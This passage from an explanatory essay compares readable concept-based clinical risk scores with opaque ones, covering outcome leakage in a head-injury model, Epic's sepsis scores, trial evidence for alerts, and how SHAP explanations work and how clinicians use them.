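| 1 | 0.92 | Earlier scan results in the notes; a question about writing style | Remove children with earlier results; reword the questions |
| 2 | 0.90 | Some coefficients contradicted medical knowledge | Require each coefficient to have the expected sign |
| 3 | 0.90 | AUC of 0.93 at Oakland but 0.71 at Mission Bay | Give the two campuses equal weight |
| 4 | 0.91 | AUC of 0.93 at Oakland and 0.80 at Mission Bay | None (final model) |

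The first model's AUC of 0.92 surprised the team, and reading the model's questions helped them find the cause. One question, "Does the note mention a brain bleed?", had a coefficient of 1.74, so a yes multiplied the odds of a diagnosis by almost six. But doctors usually learn about a brain bleed from the CT scan, and the model was supposed to help decide who needed a scan. The team found that many of the children had come from other emergency departments that had already diagnosed the injury. Their notes were written after the first hospital's scan but before the second's. After the team removed everyone with earlier scan results, 304 cases remained.

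Another question was whether the note mentioned a Glasgow Coma Scale score, a standard bedside measure of consciousness. A yes more than tripled the odds, even if the score was normal. The team concluded that the model was picking up how doctors wrote their notes, and from then on required every question to be about something the patient had or was experiencing. Doctors may also be more likely to record the score when a child worries them, in which case the model's output would partly reflect their existing suspicions.

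These two changes lowered the AUC by only 0.02, so a team that checked the AUC alone might have kept the first model. The leak had a larger effect on how the model could be used. For a child who has not had a scan, the answer to the brain-bleed question is almost always no.

The team found the difference between campuses by testing the model on each one separately, which anyone can also do with an opaque score. The model's questions helped explain the difference. The strongest concept, loss of consciousness, separated injured from uninjured children well at Oakland, a trauma center that receives more serious cases, but poorly at Mission Bay. Oakland had supplied three quarters of the data. When the team weighted the campuses equally, the coefficient for loss of consciousness fell from 4.34 to 1.58, reducing its odds ratio from about 77 to about 5.

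The final model's five concepts are loss of consciousness, altered mental state, headache, head trauma and normal gait. "Head trauma" seemed uninformative in a study of head injuries, so the team read the language model's answers for individual children. In about 5% of cases the answer was no, because staff had no witness or reliable history and only suspected an injury, as with an abandoned child.

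PECARN had an AUC of 0.75 on the same notes. A one-time list of risk factors drawn from the original PECARN research and OpenEvidence reached 0.88. These figures and those in the table come from the preprint, and some differ in the published article.

The comparison is unfair to PECARN, which is designed to miss almost no important injuries. Here the outcome was any diagnosed brain injury, and a language model extracted PECARN's inputs from notes that may not have recorded them all. At a threshold that caught about 91% of injuries, the final HACHI model correctly cleared 81% of the uninjured children (confidence interval 55% to 88%). PECARN caught 94% of injuries and cleared 56% of the uninjured children. HACHI's miss rate of nearly one injury in ten would be unacceptable in a rule for skipping scans, and PECARN missed far fewer important injuries in the test by Holmes and colleagues.

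The people who found the leaks had also built the tool, so they knew how it worked, had good reason to examine it closely and could rewrite its code. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a different team might not do as well. The study also can't show how many problems the reviewers missed.

### A secret formula for sepsis

Epic's sepsis score is the usual warning about models that nobody outside the company can inspect. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted version 1 by the time researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, with sepsis in 7% of the stays. The score's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The same article reports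 that about 12% of the alerts in the Michigan test were correct.

Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it defined sepsis using billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when a patient became septic.

The inputs were also a problem. Wong and colleagues note that version 1 used antibiotics as predictors. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so an alert that depends on the order may come too late to help. Version 1 was a weighted sum, so if its formula had been public, a doctor could have seen antibiotics in it and raised this objection before a hospital turned the score on.

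Later tests of version 1 gave very uneven results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the score did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. TechTarget, a trade news site, describes a review of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools that found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. The review's search ended in August 2025, before the large tests of version 2 came out.

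Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems, and version 2 performed better at every site and threshold. Version 1 had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2. When they set each version to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the patients version 1 flagged had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for version 2. As of August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using version 1.

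This improvement complicates the case for readable models, because version 2's trees are harder to read than the weighted sum they replaced. Epic had also addressed earlier criticisms of its methods and let each hospital retrain the model on its own patients, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the trees contributed. But after outsiders tested the bad score, Epic fixed it without making it readable. This history is stronger evidence against keeping models secret and adopting them untested than against making them complex.

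It is still hard to tell how much version 2 relies on signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. Dutta and colleagues repeated their test using only the scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis, and the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It did not fall when they used only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. Wong and colleagues found only a small drop when they used scores from before the earliest of all three kinds of order. If the model used a short list of concepts, a doctor could check whether any of them depended on a colleague's suspicion.

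### Audits of opaque models

People may be able to catch leaks in opaque models too, and Rudin accepts this in one case. A neural network for reading chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable", which was printed on some images and identified the type of machine. She says even an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed the problem.

Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, found a leak much like HACHI's. They trained a language model to predict which patients would go home the day after elective spine surgery, using 1,956 operations, 438 of which led to next-day discharge. For patients who left the next day, they kept only notes from the day of surgery. SHAP showed that the model still relied heavily on words such as "discharge" and "dc", which can reflect a surgeon's own prediction that the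 patient will go home the next day.

The researchers hid these words in the training notes and retrained the model. The AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.85, but the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, improved from 0.093 to 0.071. They didn't test whether hiding random words would have a similar effect. They acknowledge that the model may infer a hidden word from its context, and that some of the phrases may reflect legitimate planning.

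Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, use a language model to read intensive-care patients' discharge notes and predict death within 30 days of discharge. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal activity into 8,192 features. Another language model labels each feature as clinically relevant or as an artifact, such as a note template or a separator line. Mu and Chen then subtract the artifacts while training the rest of the model. They report that this method predicts better than ordinary training and lists the features behind each prediction. In a check on 30 notes, the ranking of features by importance closely matched the effect of removing each one (a rank correlation of 0.976).

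Opaque models can be audited and sometimes repaired, so the case for concepts depends on doing this better. One advantage of a short list of concepts is that a clinician can read all of it. The brain-bleed question stood out among five, and nobody had to suspect a leak from other hospitals beforehand. Cho and colleagues' program hid a word only if SHAP ranked it highly and it was on a list of discharge-related words they had written in advance, so it would not have removed a shortcut they hadn't thought of. Mu and Chen's method doesn't need such a list, but few clinicians will check 8,192 labels, and any activity the autoencoder fails to capture still reaches the prediction without a label. A short list of concepts has a similar weakness if the extracted answers contain more information than the questions ask for.

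Concepts also make some repairs simpler. The pneumonia researchers could change the asthma coefficient without retraining and know exactly whose predictions would change. But the head-injury team fixed its leaks by changing the data and instructions and training a new model, much as Cho and colleagues did. In that case, the readable questions helped people find the problem more than fix it. None of these studies had clinicians look for the same leak in both a readable model and an opaque one with SHAP, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

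## The case for opaque scores: tested performance matters more than readability

Doctors prescribe lithium to stabilize mood because trials have shown that it helps, although nobody is sure how it works. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that hospitals should judge medical software the same way, by how well it performs in tests and not by whether anyone can follow its reasoning. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable, and describes London as the figurehead of the side that argues it doesn't. The publications span six years and show neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

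### Evidence without a mechanism

London notes that doctors know little about what causes disease and how treatments work. Convincing causal stories have often turned out to be wrong. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. It took clinical trials to show that this was false. London concludes that careful testing is a better reason to trust a method than a plausible explanation. A less accurate score also harms patients, because it misses some who are ill and sends others for treatment they don't need.

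McCoy, Brenna and Chen (2021) similarly argue in *Believing in black boxes* that explanations matter only if they help with something else, such as performance or trust. Blackman and Veerapen quote several of their examples, including acetaminophen, metformin and gastric bypass surgery, which work for reasons researchers only partly understand. In another example, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent deaths, but the drugs caused more deaths.

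These examples are a good answer to anyone who demands a biological mechanism, but Rudin doesn't. A weighted sum of ten concepts shows that the model counts kidney disease, and by how much, but not why kidney disease makes an injury more likely. One critic in the review similarly argues that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient went into the decision, and can hold back if the patient is unlike the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can also compare a patient with the people in an opaque score's training data. That works for age or ethnicity, but it would not have revealed the brain-bleed question in the head-injury model.

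London also argues that the pneumonia model was correct to rate asthma patients as low-risk, because it had learned to predict the risk of death under the care that patients normally received. It would be a mistake to use the model to predict what would happen without that care. London adds that readable models can encourage this mistake, because people who see a plausible coefficient may take an association for a cause.

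This identifies the error correctly, but the pneumonia researchers wanted the score for that purpose, to decide whom to treat as outpatients. A defender of London's view could say that hospitals should test each use separately, as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. In this case, reading the model revealed the danger without such a test, which would have meant sending some asthma patients home and counting the deaths.

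### Trusting a reliable process

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) try to explain how a doctor can be justified in believing a result without following the calculation. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, the belief is justified if the process behind the result gives trustworthy results most of the time. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. If it has proved reliable, staff have good reason to trust the next dose, even though nobody can trace how the program reached it.

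The theory recognizes four kinds of evidence for reliability:

- Developers have checked the program's answers against known solutions and experimental data.
- Researchers have analyzed whether the results depend on some artificial simplification in the model.
- The methods behind the program have a record of successes and failures in earlier use.
- Experts in the field have evaluated the program and its results.

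The list comes from work on computer simulations, and Durán and Jongsma say it needs adapting for medicine. They would add transparency as another kind of evidence, so even under their theory, a readable score has an advantage over an opaque one that performs equally well.

One argument against relying on transparency alone is that a program that explains an opaque algorithm is itself opaque, so someone would have to explain that program too. This objection applies to scores that are explained afterwards. A weighted sum doesn't need a second program to explain it, but the objection does apply to a language model that supplies the answers used in the sum.

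Durán and Jongsma also separate believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable program detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, in case the infection develops. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never need them. Both groups are putting safety first. The choice depends on judgment and values, so Durán and Jongsma want doctors to discuss the options with patients or their families. They argue that doctors need to be able to explain what the treatments involve in that conversation, not how the algorithm works.

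### Doctors' own judgment

An experienced doctor may sense that a patient is about to get worse without being able to say why. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* (2020) calls the human brain a "black box" too, since people often rationalize their decisions afterwards. If hospitals accept opaque judgments from doctors, it seems inconsistent to refuse them from software that does better in tests. Software is also easier to test, because a hospital can run the same score on thousands of past patients in an afternoon.

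The same article notes that one can question a doctor about a decision. Giacobbe, Marelli and colleagues (2025), in *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence*, add two replies from the point of view of infectious-disease doctors. The first is that doctors probably reason in similar ways to one another, but machines may not reason in those ways. So even if a machine is more accurate overall, experienced doctors might easily spot and prevent its mistakes, which is a reason to use it as an assistant, not a substitute. The second is that a doctor who can't explain where a recommendation came from will find it harder to share the decision with the patient. The first reply is a guess about how well people can spot a machine's errors, and Giacobbe and colleagues say that it needs research.

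Blackman and Veerapen also make a mathematical argument. Readable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best readable model can at most equal the best model of any kind. This is true, but the two may perform equally well, and no team can choose from all possible models. Feng and colleagues had 1,600 kidney patients, and with so few, a flexible model can fit chance patterns in the sample that a simpler one would not. Blackman and Veerapen answer that developers can detect this by testing the model on patients they held back. Such a test does detect the problem, but the developers would still lack the extra patients that would fix it.

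### Consent, liability and fairness

Another objection in the review is that patients can't give informed consent to a decision that nobody can explain. Blackman and Veerapen respond that consent has never required patients to understand mechanisms. Patients already accept treatment for conditions of unknown cause, and for conditions that doctors diagnosed only by ruling out everything else.

Other critics worry about lawsuits. A doctor who can't see how a score was reached may follow it to be safe, or may struggle in court to defend having followed it. Blackman and Veerapen compare opaque scores to clinical guidelines, where about half of the recommendations rest only on expert opinion. Doctors treat guidelines as one input and depart from them when a patient's situation calls for it. The comparison is imperfect because a guideline usually states which patients it covers, so doctors can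 more easily see when it doesn't fit.

Fairness is a harder problem for this view. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) accepts much of what London says about medical uncertainty but argues that hospitals need explainable systems when they ration scarce resources. A patient refused an intensive-care bed has a claim to know the reason and challenge it. Blackman and Veerapen agree that an opaque score should not make such decisions alone, but they see no problem if a person decides and the score is only one consideration. If the score changed the decision, though, that person can't give the patient the whole reason.

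### A trial as the standard

*OASIS +* (EL-Manzalawy, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) describes an opaque model that predicted hospital deaths among intensive-care patients better than a readable score did. The readable score, OASIS (Oxford Acute Severity of Illness Score), estimates the risk of dying in the hospital from ten facts, such as age, heart rate, urine output and whether the patient is on a ventilator. Each fact earns points, and a doctor can add them up by hand. In the paper's training data, the median survivor had 30 points, which the OASIS formula converts to a 9% risk, and the median patient who died had 39 points, or 23%. The opaque model, OASIS+, feeds the same ten facts into 200 decision trees. This raised the AUC from 0.77 to 0.83, but nobody can do the calculation by hand.

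EL-Manzalawy and colleagues want hospitals to hold scores to the same standard as drugs. In a randomized trial, only some patients' doctors would see the score. If those patients do better than the rest, hospitals should adopt the score even if no one understands it. The researchers point to beta blockers, which prolong the lives of some people with heart failure, though how they do so remains poorly understood.

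This standard is stricter than accuracy alone. Critics in Blackman and Veerapen's review object that an accurate score may not help patients, since doctors respond to software differently than to their own judgment. A trial measures the score and the doctors' response together. OASIS+ had not met this standard. The team tested it on 9,566 past patients from the hospital that had supplied the training data. The results show that it ranks patients better, but not that it improves their care. Readable scores would have to pass the same test, and the evidence for HACHI's models is also retrospective.

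### Whole records instead of ten questions

The newest opaque predictors use far more than ten facts. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of models from Epic and its research partners. Comet was trained on 115 billion events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results, from the records of 118 million patients. It learned to predict the next event in a patient's history, much as a language model predicts the next word.

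To estimate a risk, Comet generates many possible futures from a patient's record. If 15 out of 100 simulated futures include a stroke within three years, the estimated risk is 15%. The same simulations can also estimate the chance of a hospital stay or a new diagnosis, so nobody has to build a separate model for each question. In tests on 78 tasks, Comet generally matched or beat task-specific models, although it did worse at predicting heart attacks, strokes and related diagnoses in patients treated for high cholesterol.

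A short list of yes-or-no questions omits most of this information, including the order of events and how fast a laboratory value was changing. Some useful patterns may not have names. Giacobbe and colleagues describe a model that used nonspecific blood tests and earlier colonization by the yeast *Candida* to distinguish *Candida* bloodstream infections from bacterial ones. They say none of them could make this distinction from a platelet count and similar results. The model caught 70% of the *Candida* infections, about as well as older models based on known risk factors, but only 16% of its positive predictions were correct. So the blood tests contain a signal that clinicians can't see, but in this case it was weak.

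Waxler and colleagues suggest that clinicians could read the simulated futures to understand a prediction. These would show which events the model predicts and in what order, but not which parts of the record led to those predictions.

Comet learns from structured entries, so it can miss what doctors record only in their notes, such as a family's account of a fall. Language models can read those notes, as in the discharge and mortality studies by Cho and colleagues and by Mu and Chen. BC-LLM and HACHI also use a language model to read notes, but keep only its answers to a few questions. An opaque model can use everything else in the text, including details that leak the outcome.

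Epic has trained a family of models called Curiosity on the same database. Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare AI* (2026) suggests uses ranging from managing chronic disease to diagnosis. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), 20 healthcare organizations were validating Curiosity in August, and Epic plans to build it into its record software in March 2027. Yale researchers tested it on 3,000 patients whom emergency departments had treated for abdominal pain and sent home. Curiosity was better than a conventional machine-learning model at predicting which patients would return and be admitted.

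All of this evidence is about forecasts, and none of it shows that patients do better. Epic's chief executive said that Curiosity can suggest answers even when there is no published study to consult. Relying on those answers to choose a treatment would be risky. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) warns that models of this general kind predict outcomes but usually don't explicitly model how an intervention would change them, so a doctor who used them this way could repeat the asthma mistake.

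### Trials of automated alerts

More specialized warning systems have reached prospective trials. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, describes two randomized trials of sepsis alerts. In one, 598 emergency patients with sepsis received either standard care or care in which the system put a warning in their record and notified a pharmacist. The alerts cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Over 28 days, the median patient in the alert group spent 24.1 days alive and out of the hospital, versus 22.5 with standard care.

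The second trial included 574 patients with sepsis at a Thai hospital. A machine-learning alert raised the share who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, but the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46. These figures don't show whether patients did better.

The first trial is the better evidence of benefit to patients, but it tested the warning and the call to the pharmacist together, so a readable score that triggered the same call might have done as well. The review also covers a study of a machine-learning alert at five hospitals, which reported an effect on deaths but did not assign patients at random.

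*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) reports a larger effect from a weaker design. Over a year, the software flagged 2,906 ward patients as being at high risk. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of them within 24 hours, and 1.06% of this group (about 15) had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the rest (about 31). But the software had flagged both groups, so the study compares patients whose doctors responded with patients whose doctors didn't. Doctors may have had good reasons not to respond, such as a patient who was already dying. Some patients may also be in the second group because their hearts stopped before anyone could respond.

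### Why a score is harder to test than a drug

Critics whom Blackman and Veerapen quote argue that a risk score's test results don't offer the same assurance as a drug trial's, because the score's performance depends on the patients, equipment and records where it is used, while a drug stays the same when it is prescribed years later in another city. One program for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand left it unable to grade many of the images. Durán and Jongsma give the example of Watson for Oncology, a cancer-care program whose reliability differed between a New York hospital and one in Copenhagen.

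Blackman and Veerapen reply that readable models have this problem too. The head-injury model, for example, did much worse on one campus than on the other. For both kinds of score, a hospital should test the score on its own patients before turning it on, choose its own threshold, and repeat the test as its patients and records change. EL-Manzalawy and colleagues go further and recommend that hospitals develop scores on their own patients and keep retraining them.

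However, retraining weakens the comparison with drugs, because a retrained score is a new score that the original trial didn't test. Few hospitals could run a trial for every update, so they would have to assume that an update with good accuracy still helps patients, an assumption the trial was supposed to make unnecessary.

A score can also appear inaccurate because doctors act on it successfully. Suppose a score gives 100 patients a 20% risk of cardiac arrest, and their doctors prevent half of the 20 expected arrests. The hospital will record only ten arrests, and the score will seem to have predicted twice the true risk. If the hospital then retrains the score on these patients, the new version will underestimate the risk for similar patients, just as the pneumonia models treated asthma as protective. The hospital could avoid this by continuing to hide the score from the doctors of some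 randomly chosen patients, but some of those patients might then miss care that would have saved them.

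## The case for explaining an opaque score afterwards

A hospital can also keep the score that performs best in testing and add an explanation to each prediction. For instance, the screen might show a sepsis score of 60 and list a fast breathing rate and low blood pressure as the inputs that raised it most. The model doesn't change, so it loses no accuracy.

Critics such as Rudin object that these explanations don't reproduce the model's calculation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) accepts this but argues that the explanations are still useful. It points out that people also rely on doctors' explanations, even though these may be rationalizations too. It also cites an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if its inputs changed. A doctor who can predict this can better judge how much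 weight to give the score. Whether an explanation gives doctors this ability depends on the method used to produce it, and SHAP is one of the most popular.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. In Lundberg and Lee's version (*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, 2017), the players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction.

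*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example with two inputs. A model assigns a risk of 80 to patients who have both a fever and a cough, and 0 to everyone else. The four combinations of fever and cough are equally common, so the average risk is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, SHAP has to divide the 60 points above the average between the two symptoms.

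To do this, the program reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much the expected risk changes at each step. If it reveals the fever first, the expected risk rises from 20 to 40, because half of the patients with a fever also have a cough. Revealing the cough then raises it from 40 to 80. The program repeats this for every possible order and takes the average:

| Order | Points for fever | Points for cough |
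|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 20 | 40 |
| Cough first | 40 | 20 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 30 | 30 |

When the researchers asked 34 people online to divide the 60 points themselves, an equal split was the most common answer.

The general formula for input i, in a model with M inputs, is

φ_i = sum over S of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

S is each possible set of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f(S) is the expected prediction when only those inputs are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

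Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is the only additive method that meets three conditions. The values must add up to the model's output, a missing input must get zero, and an input's value must never fall when the model changes to rely on it more. An older method for decision trees failed the last condition because it considered the inputs in only one order. If the model changes to add 10 points for any cough, the risk for a patient with both symptoms becomes 90, the average becomes 25, and the SHAP value for cough rises from 30 to 35. The older method could lower its value for cough from 40 to 25 just because the new tree checked for a cough first.

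A model with 30 inputs has more than 500 million sets to consider for each input, so programs use shortcuts. Decision trees have a fast, exact method, with which Lundberg and colleagues could explain a model with 1,000 trees and 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds. For neural networks, programs usually estimate the values from a sample of the sets.

Handling the inputs that the program hasn't revealed yet is harder, because most models can't make a prediction with missing values. The program can fill them in from patients who match on the revealed inputs, but this can give credit to an input that the model never uses. In Rudin's example of a score that ignores race, SHAP could still credit race, because knowing a patient's race changes the expected values of the inputs that the score does use.

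The other option is to fill the gaps with values from randomly chosen patients. This avoids the false credit but can create impossible patients, such as a pregnant 80-year-old. Nobody knows whether the model's predictions for such patients mean anything. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) note that people can deliberately fool SHAP, and relay the advice to keep unrealistic combinations of values out of the calculation.

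### What clinicians do with the explanations

In 2020, Diprose and colleagues surveyed 170 physicians about a hypothetical machine-learning calculator for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. According to *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, the calculator gave a recommended action and a risk estimate, which was presented in different ways. Most of the physicians (88%) preferred an output with an explanation, and those who understood the output better also tended to trust it more, but the explanation method did not change what they intended to do.

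*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* points out that the survey never asked physicians to give up accuracy for an explanation. The survey also compared explained outputs with unexplained ones, so the 88% doesn't show that physicians would choose an explained opaque score over a readable one. The physicians were reacting to an imaginary calculator rather than treating patients.

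Clinicians can learn to read SHAP values. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians eight assessments each, based on real patients. The clinicians interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments (98%), and all 30 preferred the screen with SHAP values to the one without. They also said every time that the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm had reached its result, but this finding is weaker because it is their own opinion. Someone can correctly read that a lab result raised the score without being able to predict what the score would be if the result were normal.

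In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), surgeons and physicians accepted a program's advice more when it came with an explanation designed for clinicians than when it came with SHAP or no explanation. The 63 participants decided on blood products for patients about to have surgery, before and after they saw the advice. Each format had six case descriptions, and the researchers counterbalanced the design so that the order would not favor one format. Clinicians who accepted the advice more also tended to report more trust and satisfaction.

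However, a convincing explanation could also lead clinicians to accept bad advice. Acceptance may also depend on how the explanation is worded. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, among members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more, but once the researchers took format into account, the only clear advantage was for Occlusion-1 in text over SHAP in a chart. Much of the preference was therefore probably for text. The clinical explanations for blood products may have had the same advantage if they read like ordinary medical prose.

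An explanation doesn't always make advice more influential. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, 32 physicians each estimated the chance of survival for 59 patients, then saw a program's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far each physician moved towards the program's estimate, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way. The median was 0.35 without an explanation and 0.31 with one.

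In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explained AI had more influence than a readable rule. The average agreement rate was 0.42 for advice from the Centor score, a simple rule for strep throat, and 0.63 for advice from an AI model that showed how much each input contributed. It was highest, at 0.76, when the AI gave examples instead. Figures on the AI's general performance, with no explanation of the individual prediction, produced about as much agreement as showing the input contributions, which is evidence against the view that SHAP-style lists are what persuade clinicians.

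### Explanations or validation

Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) argue that explanations can help people study a model's behavior in general but can mislead them about a single prediction. As Cinà and colleagues summarize the argument, users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular patient, so they fall back on intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues think a better safeguard is thorough validation, which means testing how well the model performs on different groups of patients.

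*Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a set of interviews with cardiovascular staff, shows how clinicians can judge an explanation by intuition. Most participants liked SHAP once someone had explained its units. One clinician was pleased that the top input was NT-proBNP, a blood test used in heart failure, because that "matches what I would have guessed". But a prediction can be wrong even when its top input is expected, and an unexpected input may be a real warning sign. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

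Ghassemi's worry is partly about excessive trust. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a 2020 talk by Ghassemi, describes an experiment in which people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula. This is at least as much a problem for concept-based models, because a visible formula is their main attraction. DHInsights (2026) reported an experiment with skin images in which adding explanations sometimes did more harm than good.

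Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images. If a program highlights part of a scan, a doctor may see a kidney there, but can't know whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. Entries in a health record already have clear meanings, so if the explanation lists body mass index and glucose, a doctor can at least consider whether those are sensible reasons. But the list doesn't show how the model combined them.

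Supporters of explaining scores afterwards also argue that a hospital can both explain a model and validate it. Trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation may show that a model is clinically implausible before anyone pays for a trial. For example, SHAP showed that the spine-surgery model from Cho and colleagues relied on the word "discharge". But the researchers learned this by looking across many predictions, which is a use of explanation that Ghassemi and colleagues accept.

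Validation is also limited, because it can show that one alert in five is correct but not which one. In the talk, Ghassemi proposed telling doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because the patient is unlike the people in its training data. Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining explanations with such warnings, and requiring doctors to record their own judgment before they see the model's prediction.

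### Faithful and unfaithful methods

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that different explanation methods can contradict each other about the same prediction. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested which methods best match what a model actually does. They trained three kinds of neural network on hospital records to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes), then used the methods to explain about 1,000 predictions for each task.

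To score a method, they removed the inputs it had ranked as important and measured how far the predicted probability fell. Then they did the same with the inputs it had ranked as unimportant. A faithful method should produce a large drop the first time and a small one the second. They also included a baseline that picked inputs at random:

| Method | Times it beat random picks |
|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 |
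| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 |

LIME, which fits a small weighted regression to the model's predictions for cases similar to one patient's, did worst overall. Fan and colleagues also judged DeepLIFT and GIM, which trace a prediction back through the network, too unreliable.

The most faithful method works only on networks with attention, which computes how much weight to give each part of a patient's history. Raw attention weights can be a poor guide to what drove a prediction, so the method combines them with gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to small changes. An alternative, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients as the inputs move from reference values to the patient's own. The attention-based method beat it in four of six comparisons and was about 15 times faster.

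Fan and colleagues recommend adding attention to models that lack it, and say this doesn't make their predictions worse. But in their results, adding it to one network lowered the AUC from 0.958 to 0.944 for death and from 0.860 to 0.845 for ketoacidosis. A second measure of ranking barely changed, so attention may make predictions worse, though the effect seems small.

They advise against SHAP for these networks because explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality data would take about 300 hours. That is roughly eight seconds per patient, which a doctor with one patient could tolerate, but it would be a problem for a score that updates every 15 minutes for a whole hospital. The estimate doesn't apply to tree-based scores such as Epic's version 2, which can use a much faster SHAP method for trees.

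The benchmark measures how faithfully an explanation reflects the model, so a method could score perfectly while explaining a bad prediction. It also covers only one hospital database, and no clinicians took part.

### SHAP values and coefficients

A SHAP value describes one prediction, compared with an average, from a model that stays hidden. A coefficient is part of the model and helps determine every prediction. The two are easiest to compare in a weighted sum, where Lundberg and Lee show that, if the inputs are independent, the SHAP value is

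coefficient × (patient's value − average value)

In the invented readmission model, the coefficient is 1.1 for kidney disease and 0.7 for living alone. Suppose 20% of patients have kidney disease and 30% live alone. Mrs. A has kidney disease and lives alone, so her SHAP values are 1.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.88 and 0.7 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.49, in log-odds. If the hospital compared her with patients at a kidney clinic, 80% of whom have kidney disease, her SHAP value for kidney disease would fall to 0.22, although her risk would still be 45% and the coefficient 1.1.

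The difference matters when a clinician wants to know what would happen if an input changed. If Mrs. A turns out not to have kidney disease, her log-odds fall by the full coefficient of 1.1, and her risk falls from 45% to 21%. In the fever example, if the cough was a charting error, the risk would fall from 80 to 0, because the model gives no risk to a patient with only a fever. A doctor might expect it to fall only to 50, because cough has a SHAP value of 30. The SHAP values are correct, but they don't show that the two symptoms raise the risk only when they occur together.

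A committee deciding whether to approve a readable model with ten coefficients can read them and know how the model will treat every combination of answers. SHAP values explain an opaque model's scores only for the patients they were computed for, so a dangerous pattern in a rare group may not appear. The committee can also repair the readable model by changing a coefficient, whereas changing a SHAP value would change only the explanation.

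The difference matters much less to a doctor who only wants to know which entries to check for one patient. If someone has typed a heart rate of 210 instead of 110, a faithful SHAP list may put it near the top, and the doctor can correct it and rerun the model. If the hidden score is a weighted sum, SHAP values contain much the same information as the coefficients once the average of each input is known.

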